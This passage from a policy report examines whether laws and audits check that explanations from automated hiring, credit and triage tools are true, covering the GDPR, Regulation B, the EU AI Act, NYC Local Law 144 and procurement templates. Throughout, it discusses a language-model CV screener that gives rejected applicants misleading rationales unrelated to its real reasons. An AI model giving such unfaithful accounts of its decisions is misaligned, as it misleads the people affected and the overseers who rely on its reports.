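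The Court also did not order the company to hand over the expert's comparison list. It held that a formula alone is not an adequate explanation, so someone could still argue that a person is entitled to both the formula and a readable explanation. Someone in CK's position could also argue that a right to a true explanation implies some means of checking it. The judgment doesn't rule this out, but a court would have to accept the argument in another case.

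### Handing the evidence to an authority or a court

The comparison list would have contained other customers' personal data, and the company regarded its algorithm as a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

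Someone outside the company can therefore obtain the material needed for a check. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court must then independently verify the company's information. The Court of Justice answered only that they must balance the competing interests, which leaves them free to check the explanation but does not require it.

Data protection authorities have the legal powers to check whether an explanation is true. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them demand all the information they need for their tasks and gives them access to a company's data-processing equipment. Access to the equipment could matter more for a language model, since an authority couldn't learn the effect of Daniel's name from documents about the screener. It would have to run the screener on altered CVs, using the employer's own prompts and settings.

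Leaving the check to an authority disadvantages the person concerned. Richard de la Tour reports the Vienna court's worry that people who never see the details can't judge for themselves whether an explanation is accurate, and so can't contest the decision properly.

The right is also clearest for decisions based solely on automated processing. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court held that a credit score is such a decision when another company draws strongly on it. If a recruiter genuinely makes the decision, an employer can argue that the right doesn't apply.

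### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US credit law has a similar standard of truth and is more specific about what a list of reasons must contain. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, requires lenders that refuse credit, close an account or worsen its terms to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. Regulation B contains the detailed rules under the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on them.

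The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the part of the Regulation B commentary that covers these notices, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender. A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

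The commentary applies the same standard to human decisions. If a loan officer decides, the reasons must relate to what that officer actually reviewed in the applicant's file. Many lenders use a model and then an officer, and the reasons must then come from the stage that the application failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but an officer refuses the loan because of unstable employment, the lender must report the officer's reason, even if the model also scored employment. If the score falls between passing and failing and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

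An accurate notice can still tell an applicant very little. The CFPB advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also lets lenders name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so a lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant can't be sure from such a reason which change would have helped, which makes the reason harder to check.

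Lenders also have some choice about which reasons to report. For scoring systems that give points for each factor, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 75 and the applicant has 60 points.

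| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Income | 30 | 28 | 34 |

The largest shortfall is in payment history under the first method (15 points) and in length of residence under the second (12 points). A lender that gave one reason could name either. The commentary also allows any other method that produces substantially similar results. Researchers dispute how to apply these rules to machine learning.

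If a lender uses a points system, anyone who has the score sheet and the averages can check the notice by arithmetic. A lender that uses a more complicated model has no such score sheet and has to rely on a feature attribution, which may be inaccurate.

### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

In its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders not to use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders could not defend themselves by saying they didn't understand their own methods.

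A footnote in the circular came close to requiring lenders to test their explanations. The CFPB said that explanation methods applied after a decision only approximate the model, and that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations". It acknowledged that this might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. The footnote didn't specify a method or a pass mark, or require a record of results. Even so, a lender that had never compared its explanations with its model's behaviour would have struggled to show that it could validate them.

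A second circular, from 2023, concerned sample notices with ready-made lists of reasons. In the passage that Compliance Alliance reproduces, the CFPB warned lenders not to rely on the unmodified list if it didn't contain their actual principal reasons.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with a 2024 circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The trade association America's Credit Unions reports in its summary, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, that the CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

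The circulars interpreted Regulation B, and withdrawing them didn't change its text. The commentary still requires lenders to describe the actual factors accurately. Under an appendix to the regulation, a lender whose real reason isn't on the sample form must still add it, or tick "other" and explain, as the CFPB sets out. A lender that gives false reasons therefore still breaks the rule. But the withdrawal removed the regulator's explicit statement that lenders must be able to validate the approximations behind their reasons.

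In April 2026, the CFPB published a larger change to Regulation B, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), to take effect 90 days later. Under the rule, the Act does not impose liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes for particular groups. It does not change the duty to give reasons in section 1002.9.

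The change may make accurate reasons more important to applicants who suspect discrimination. Under the revised commentary, a neutral criterion violates the Act only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. An applicant can hardly begin to show this without knowing which criteria affected the decision.

The CFPB does require one kind of testing, but of predictions rather than explanations. A scoring system that uses age as a predictive factor must meet certain statistical standards, and the lender must revalidate it periodically, which it could do by checking how many borrowers in each score band fall behind on their payments. A system could pass this testing even if every refusal notice gave the wrong reasons.

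Banking supervisors don't fill the gap. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced new joint guidance with two other regulators on validating models. The guidance excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing fast. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, so they may go further.

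A lender can test its reasons voluntarily, and Regulation B encourages some forms of self-testing. If the lender corrects any likely violations it finds, agencies and applicants can't obtain the results or use them in a case against it. It is unclear whether this protection would cover rerunning a credit model on altered applications. If it did, more lenders might run such tests, but agencies and applicants, who have the most reason to check the results, couldn't see them.

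All these rules concern credit. No general federal law requires a private employer to give a rejected applicant reasons, and New York City's law on hiring tools requires an audit of the tools' results but not of the reasons they produce. In most of the United States, Daniel would have no legal right to the explanation he received, which misled him.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a newer right to an explanation, which applies even when the decision isn't fully automated. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act marked up with recent changes, gives the wording of this right in Article 86. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers it harmful to their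 health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can require the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

Annex III covers systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, triage emergency patients, or assess people's credit or eligibility for public benefits. The CV screener and the triage tool therefore both appear to be on the list. Article 86 doesn't apply where EU law already gives someone the same right, so it will matter most where a person makes the final decision and the GDPR right is in doubt, such as when a nurse accepts the urgency level the triage tool suggests.

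Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" but doesn't use the words "accurate" or "actually". The Court of Justice found a standard of truth in the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information", and a court could well read Article 86 the same way. Until one does, a deployer might argue that it had complied by stating that software compared Daniel's CV with the job description and found no team leadership. That statement describes the system's role and a main element of the decision as the employer understood it.

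Article 86 also places the duty to explain on the employer or hospital that uses the system, which may have bought the tool and know only the rationale shown on the screen. In CK's case, the company that had calculated the score had to explain it.

The provider's technical documentation would help only a little. The Act requires it to describe the system's general logic and the relevance of its parameters, and to include an assessment of the technical measures deployers need to interpret the output. None of these items has to include evidence that the explanations are faithful.

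Anyone with grounds to believe that a deployer has infringed the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 86 doesn't require it to test the disputed explanation. The Act explicitly lets the European Commission examine general-purpose models, such as the language model underneath a CV screener, through a programming interface or their source code. That power is for checking whether the model's provider complies with the Act and for investigating systemic risks, so it offers little help to someone disputing one rejection.

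It isn't clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including hiring and triage tools. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties that follow from that classification.

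The amendment postpones three specific sections, but it doesn't list Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, or Annex III, which names the systems concerned, among the postponed provisions. On a literal reading, the right in Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. Legislators could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

The opposing argument is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and listed systems get that status from Article 6, which is in one of the postponed sections. As originally adopted, Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, so being on the list doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. On this reading, no listed hiring or triage tool is legally high-risk until December 2027, and Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then.

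Neither reading is obviously wrong. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, gives the new dates for the requirements in Sections 1 to 3, which is consistent with both readings. The Commission's guidance on classifying high-risk systems might help, but it was still a draft when Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, wrote about it in August. The Act lists subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, but does not name Article 86 among them.

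If a deployer waits until December 2027 to give explanations and a court adopts the literal reading, the deployer will have denied people a right they already had. Preparing now to give explanations avoids that risk.

### California, Colorado and the United Kingdom

California, Colorado and the UK also require organisations to give people information about automated decisions. Their rules have been changing quickly, so the details below, which are current to the end of 2025, may have been amended since.

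California's privacy agency completed its regulations on automated decision-making in September 2025. They cover significant decisions, including those about jobs, loans and healthcare, in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A consumer can ask a business for information about the technology's logic, and the answer must enable them to understand how the technology processed their personal information to produce an output about them. This implies that the explanation must be true, because an account of some other process wouldn't give them that understanding. The regulations don't expressly require the business to test the explanation. Businesses that were already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

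Colorado's AI law, passed in 2024, is closer to Regulation B. If a high-risk system is a substantial factor in an adverse decision about someone's job, loan or other important service, the deployer must disclose the principal reasons and describe how, and how much, the system contributed. The person can correct wrong data and appeal. The law requires impact assessments, but they focus on discrimination and don't expressly include a test of the stated reasons. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 to allow more time for revisions.

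The UK kept the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions after it left the EU. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* came later, so UK courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions, but organisations must still give people information about significant ones and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act doesn't expressly require anyone to check whether that information is true to how the decision was made.

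### The laws compared

| Law | Standard of truth | Duty to test the explanation | Who can check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" | None stated | Data protection authority or court |
| US Regulation B | Must "accurately describe" the factors actually considered or scored | None stated; the 2022 circular on validating approximations is withdrawn | Federal regulators and courts |
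| EU AI Act, Article 86 | "Clear and meaningful"; accuracy not mentioned | None stated | Market surveillance authority or court |
| California regulations (end of 2025) | Must enable the person to understand how the technology produced the output | None stated | State privacy agency or attorney general |
| Colorado AI law (end of 2025) | Must disclose the principal reasons | None stated | State attorney general |
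| UK data protection law (end of 2025) | "Meaningful information about the logic involved"; courts need not follow the EU judgment | None stated | Data protection regulator or court |

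## What a bias audit of a hiring tool measures

A bias audit compares a tool's results across groups such as sexes or races. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires such audits. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, no other jurisdiction had required them for commercial software before. If Daniel had applied for a job at an office in the city, the employer might have needed to have its CV screener audited within the past year. The audit could have shown that the screener selected men less often than women, but it would not have examined the reason given in his rejection letter.

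The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and sets out the detailed requirements in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

### Which tools need an audit

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output" about an applicant, such as a score, a label, a ranking or a recommendation to interview. It applies to screening at any stage and to final decisions. It doesn't apply when an employer searches a CV database for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job.

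The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under DCWP's rules, this happens if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. The same screener therefore needs an audit at an employer that rejects everyone the tool marks "reject", but not at one that gives its recommendation the same weight as a skills test and a phone interview.

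DCWP defines a simplified output as a prediction or a classification. The screener's "reject" fits that definition, but the paragraph of reasons that follows it doesn't appear to.

### Who does the audit, and with what data

The auditor must be independent. This rules out anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either. The city has no list of approved auditors, according to DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A vendor can commission an audit of its own tool, but the employer is responsible for making sure the tool has been audited.

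Auditors normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants. Several employers can pool their records, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If applicants' sex or race is missing from the records, the auditor can't guess it from their names.

If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data instead but must explain where it came from. DCWP sets no other requirements for test data. An auditor could therefore use pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, like those in the experiments on rationales, but would still have to report only how often the tool selected each group.

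An ordinary audit requires little more than a table of each applicant's sex, race or ethnicity, and result. The auditor can do every required calculation without opening a CV, reading a rationale or running the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In practice, according to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the inner workings of a vendor's software.

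### Selection rates and impact ratios

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool selected. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In this invented example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 180 | 36% | 36 / 40 = 0.90 |

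Suppose that every rationale the tool wrote for these 1,000 people misstated the reason for its decision. Rejected applicants read that they lacked leadership experience, when the tool had rejected them because of the layout of their CVs. The audit does not use the rationales as inputs, so the figures in the table would be the same if every rationale were faithful, or if the tool had written none.

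A tool can also give faithful explanations and have a poor impact ratio. If it rejected everyone with a career break and gave that as the reason, its explanations would be faithful, but it might select far fewer women than men. An impact ratio, good or bad, is therefore not evidence of whether an employer has checked the tool's explanations.

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't appear in the broader comparisons. In one example from DCWP's rules, the impact ratio is 0.98 for women overall but 0.79 for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of those 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because such small groups give unstable results, the auditor can leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The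 published summary must still include the group's size, its selection rate, and the auditor's justification for leaving out the ratio.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. In DCWP's example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" put 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women above the median, which gives women a ratio of 0.82. This method ignores how far a score is from the median, so if the median is 50, scores of 51 and 95 count the same.

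An impact ratio is also weaker evidence about the effect of a name than a counterfactual test, because it compares different people instead of two versions of one CV. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men, the tool may select a larger share of them for that reason alone. The ratio could also be near 1 because a bias towards one sex cancels out a difference in qualifications, or because names help some applicants and harm others.

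The same gap in percentage points can produce very different ratios. A 4-point gap, about the size Arcuschin and colleagues found for female names, gives a ratio of 0.90 if the rates are 40% and 36%, but 0.60 if they are 10% and 6%.

### No pass mark

Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. DCWP tells employers that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In the "culture fit" example, the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

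Many people nevertheless treat 0.80 as a pass mark. The figure comes from the "four-fifths rule" in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, and DCWP describes its calculations as consistent with those guidelines. Under the rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests possible discrimination and a need to investigate further. *Null Compliance* describes it as a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of 0.80 doesn't settle whether a tool discriminates. In the table above, the ratio would fall below 0.80 only if the tool selected fewer than 160 of the 500 women.

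### What employers publish and what applicants learn

Before using the tool, the employer must post on its website the date of the latest audit and a summary of the results. The summary includes the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool and keep all this online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

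At least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer must notify applicants who live in the city that it will use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The employer can give this notice in a general statement on its website. It must also publish its policy on keeping applicants' data and explain how to request details of the type and source of the data the tool uses.

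The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process or an adjustment for a disability, if one is available. The city's rules expressly don't require employers to offer another process, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls this provision a right to "opt out".

Applicants receive the notice before the tool has assessed them, so it can't explain their results. The rules require employers to explain where the audit data came from and, if they refuse a request for information about the tool's data, why disclosing it would break the law or interfere with an investigation. Employers don't have to explain why the tool rejected someone. Giving Daniel a false reason would not fall under either type of violation that DCWP listed in a presentation to the audit industry: failing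 to meet the requirements for using a tool and failing to give the required notices.

### The enforcement record

Few employers seem to have published audits in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

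These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without a report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't substantially assist its decisions. The researchers contacted employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation.

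The published results may also be unrepresentative. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.80. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market have ratios below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer has a reason to withhold a low ratio, since it could help someone sue the employer for discrimination. The researchers couldn't establish whether selective publication explains the high ratios.

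In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarise it in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits. DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies. It found one case of non-compliance, according to DLA Piper, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting.

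The Comptroller's staff also tested the city's complaints system. Three-quarters of their test calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to review audits more thoroughly and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to create a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

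If DCWP keeps these promises, the city will probably get more reliable impact ratios. But none of the kinds of violation the Comptroller's staff found concerned the tools' explanations, because the law sets no requirements for explanations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how the tools affect employees.

### The UK regulator's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has audited recruitment tools much more broadly. Between August 2023 and May 2024, it audited consenting companies that develop or provide these tools. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes the results. The audits covered bias, accuracy, transparency, human review, security, how much data the tools collected, and who was legally responsible for that data. The auditors made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted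 97% in full and the rest in part.

The auditors checked whether people received "clear non-technical explanations that they could understand". These explanations, usually in a privacy policy, covered how a tool processes personal information in general, not the reasons for an individual result. The ICO wanted them to include "the logic involved in making predictions or producing outputs", but it found that several policies mentioned AI only in broad terms or not at all. One company's policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the company's.

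The ICO's report doesn't describe any test of whether a stated reason had driven a result. The auditors read policies and technical documents and interviewed staff, and the report's account of their methods doesn't mention running tools on altered applications. In the report, a tool's accuracy is how well its outputs match expected results, which is separate from whether its explanations are faithful. The ICO does tell recruiters to check that privacy information is "clear, accurate, and detailed", and suggests that providers review it regularly, especially before they change how a tool works.

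One good practice in the report comes closer to a test of explanations. Some providers checked a random sample of the grades their tool had given to written applications, including how it had scored and weighted each part. A reviewer who can see the real weights could compare them with the reasons given to a candidate. The providers did this to make sure the grades were fair and accurate, and the report doesn't mention any comparison with explanations.

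The auditors did compare a company's statements with its system's behaviour on another subject, data retention. One company's privacy policy promised to keep candidates' profiles for a year. The auditors found that the year began again whenever the company updated a profile, so it was keeping most of its database indefinitely. The policy was clear but untrue in practice. A regulator could similarly compare a company's account of how its tool scores people with what the tool does, although this would take more work than checking a retention period.

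These audits also excluded generative AI, so they provide no evidence about rationales written by a language model like the one that rejected Daniel.

The ICO returned to recruitment in 2026 with *Recruitment rewired*, a report based on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers and described as "not an audit or investigation". It concluded that many employers were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, and so had to apply the UK's safeguards for fully automated decisions. The ICO told employers to improve what they tell candidates about automated decisions and to expand their monitoring for bias. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), advises employers to explain the logic and likely consequences of these decisions clearly and at the right time, and warns that a brief mention in a general privacy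 notice is unlikely to be enough.

The ICO's work shows that an audit can cover much more than New York's does and still not test whether explanations are faithful. The ICO has also published questions for organisations to ask when buying these tools, but those are a separate kind of check.

### The case for a narrow audit

Limiting an audit to selection rates has practical advantages. Such an audit should be relatively cheap, since the auditor mainly needs records of who applied and who was selected, and the calculation is simple. A faithfulness test requires the applicants' files and enough access to the tool to run it again, which a vendor may refuse. A cheaper audit is also easier to require of small employers and to repeat every year.

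A standard calculation, which faithfulness tests don't yet have, also makes results easier to compare. An employer can see whether its ratio has changed since last year, and a journalist can compare two employers. These comparisons are only approximate, because employers can pool their data with others or limit it to certain periods. Two ratios of 0.90 may come from different kinds of job and very different applicants.

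The strongest argument for a narrow audit is that it targets discrimination, which can shut people out of work whether or not they receive a truthful explanation. An impact ratio can also reveal an unequal result without anyone guessing its cause. If a tool penalised a hobby more common among women, the women's selection rate would fall even if no auditor had thought to test for hobbies.

Even a poorly enforced audit can change what employers do. *Null Compliance* suggests that the law's main benefit may be that it makes employers measure their tools' results and consider whether they need the tools at all. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Adding a harder test could lead more employers to argue that the law doesn't cover them, particularly while they can largely decide for themselves whether it does.

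These are good reasons to keep the impact ratio, and perhaps to keep faithfulness testing out of this particular law, but the ratio is not a substitute for testing explanations. DCWP describes its requirements as minimums, so an employer can ask its auditor to run counterfactual tests on a sample of rationales at the same time. The employer wouldn't have to publish the results, because the city doesn't require them in the summary.

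## What buyers ask about explanations of hiring and triage tools

An organisation buying a CV screener or a triage tool can ask for evidence about the tool's explanations before paying, when the vendor has the most reason to cooperate. Together, four government templates from Canada, the UK and the US cover whether a system gives reasons, whether people can understand them, and how the system produces them. None includes a question about whether the reasons match how the system made its decisions.

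### How a procurement assessment works

Suppose Daniel's employer is choosing its screener. It writes down what it needs and sends several vendors a questionnaire. Each vendor sends back written answers and supporting documents, such as a user manual, a security certificate or a bias audit. The employer scores the answers, watches demonstrations, chooses a vendor and signs a contract. Among other things, the contract sets out what the employer may inspect later.

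Vendors are describing their own products when they answer a buyer's questions, so the buyer can rely on the answers only as far as it has checked them. In the ACLU's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), which the US civil liberties group uses for its own purchases, vendors answer yes, no or not applicable and must indicate what evidence supports their responses. The Australian Government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026) accompanies its questions with lists of what to check in the answers and what to record. Its first question on explainability is how the buyer can understand why the system produced a particular output, which a vendor could answer by showing a sample rationale.

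The employer could check a claim about explanations at three stages. When it requests the vendor's other documents, it can also ask for the vendor's own test results. Before choosing a vendor, it can run the screener on CVs it supplies, including altered copies. After signing, it can repeat the test on the live system if the contract allows. An ordinary demonstration is a poor substitute because the vendor usually picks the CVs and the audience sees only that the reasons read well.

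Scoring can penalise vendors that test their explanations. In an invented example, explanations are worth 5 points out of 100. Vendor A writes that its reasons are clear and attaches some good examples. Vendor B attaches a test showing that, in 6% of cases, its reasons left out the factor that changed the decision. An employer that gives A 5 points and B 3 penalises the only vendor that checked its reasons. It could instead award the points for the quality of the evidence and decide separately what rate of omission it will accept.

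### Four templates, four kinds of question

A buyer can ask whether a system gives an explanation, whether users can understand it, how the system produces it, and what evidence shows it is faithful. A vendor might answer the first three questions with "yes, beside every score", "recruiters find it easy to read" and "a language model writes it after scoring the CV". All three answers could be true of the screener that rejected Daniel.

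The table counts the questions or provisions of each kind in the four templates. It includes only those that refer to explanations, reasons, or how people interpret the system's output.

| Template | Is there one? | Can users understand it? | How is it produced? | What evidence shows it is faithful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (2025 wording) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
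| GovAI Coalition FactSheet | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (guidance first published in 2023) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US federal purchasing memo M-25-22 (2025) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is the closest of the four to an ordinary vendor questionnaire. The coalition, a group of US state and local governments, wrote it for agencies to send to companies selling AI. It has one row on explanations, with two questions: how the system explains its predictions, and whether experts, users and the people affected can understand its outcomes. Elsewhere, the coalition asks whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the system's bias, accuracy or disparate impact, and whether the agency can review the study. The coalition could add one sentence asking the same about studies of the system's explanations.

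Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, government bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. Central government departments have to complete a record for each significant tool, and a department that bought its tool must get many of the details from the supplier. In the 2023 version, the fields on decision-making and technical specification don't mention explanations, although an organisation could describe them under the information the tool provides to staff. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* lists a later update to the template, so the current fields may differ.

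The guidance's worked example is a careful record of a tool whose explanations nobody tests. A fictional council uses software to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. The software gives a brief written explanation of each allocation, and staff can see how different factors contributed. The supplier regularly tests whether the software runs without errors and meets its objectives. The council checks whether children of different sexes and religions are equally likely to get their preferred school, and counts overrides and successful appeals. An appeal is likely to succeed only if it shows that the council applied the admissions criteria incorrectly, and an explanation that named the wrong criterion could hide that mistake.

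### How Canada scores the answers

Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions, including systems they have bought. They complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then publish the results. One assessment on the Government of Canada's open-data portal covers a staffing pilot with a hiring tool called Knockri.

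The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of every question, including four about explanations. Departments must state whether the system can produce reasons when required, whether its process will be hard to interpret or explain, what information people need to interpret its output, and whether its audit trail (the log of what the system did) records information that can help generate an explanation. They must also describe the criteria the system applies to people's data, but that question is about how the system makes decisions rather than how it explains them.

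The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions that measure risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 that measure safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that scores at least 80% on safeguards may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, for instance on peer review and human involvement.

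Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. The department has 61 safeguard points and needs 62 for the deduction. Answering "yes" to the question about producing reasons could supply the missing point. The risk score would then fall to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. A department could therefore qualify for lighter requirements because its system writes reasons, whether or not they are faithful.

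The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. For questions about safeguards this is cautious, because the department gets no credit for them. But when the question is whether the process is difficult to explain, the lowest-scoring option appears to be "no", so a department that didn't know whether it could explain its system would record it as easy to explain.

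Answers about explanations can have little effect on a system's assessed level of impact. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which uses an older version of the questionnaire, covers a model that sorts a backlog of recalculations of unemployment benefit. The model predicts whether each recalculation will raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the department can then close the cases with no predicted change. The department answered that the process would not be difficult to explain, but that the system could not produce reasons. The second answer scored no points, and the system still received Level I, the lowest level of impact.

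Both answers may be honest, because a department can describe a method in general without being able to explain a single result. But when the form asked for the criteria used to evaluate people's data, the department gave the type of model and the source of the data, but no criteria. A claimant whose case the department closed could not learn from this answer which factors had counted. Officers check some closed cases at random, and they carry out a recalculation if the claimant gets in touch.

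Reviewers in Canada's process could challenge such answers. Departments must be ready to provide documentary evidence on request, and the Government of Canada's *Liste de vérification de l’examen*, a checklist for people reviewing an assessment, includes whether the evidence supports the answers. A reviewer who took this literally could ask for proof that the system's stated reasons are its real ones. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives grounds for that request, because it requires departments to give people a meaningful explanation of "how and why the decision was made", which a false account doesn't provide.

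### Testing powers in US federal purchasing

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, gives buyers much stronger powers to test what they buy. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025. It probably covers a product whose main purpose is to screen CVs with AI, but it doesn't cover ordinary commercial products with some AI inside, such as word processors.

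OMB doesn't ask for much on explanations. It encourages agencies to obtain documents that support explainability, which it defines as an agency's "ability to provide evidence or reasons for system output". It adds that clear documentation that individual users can understand helps a lot. Despite the word "evidence", this definition doesn't belong in the last column of the table, because an agency could meet it by pointing out that Daniel's CV lists no team leadership, without showing that this was why the screener rejected him.

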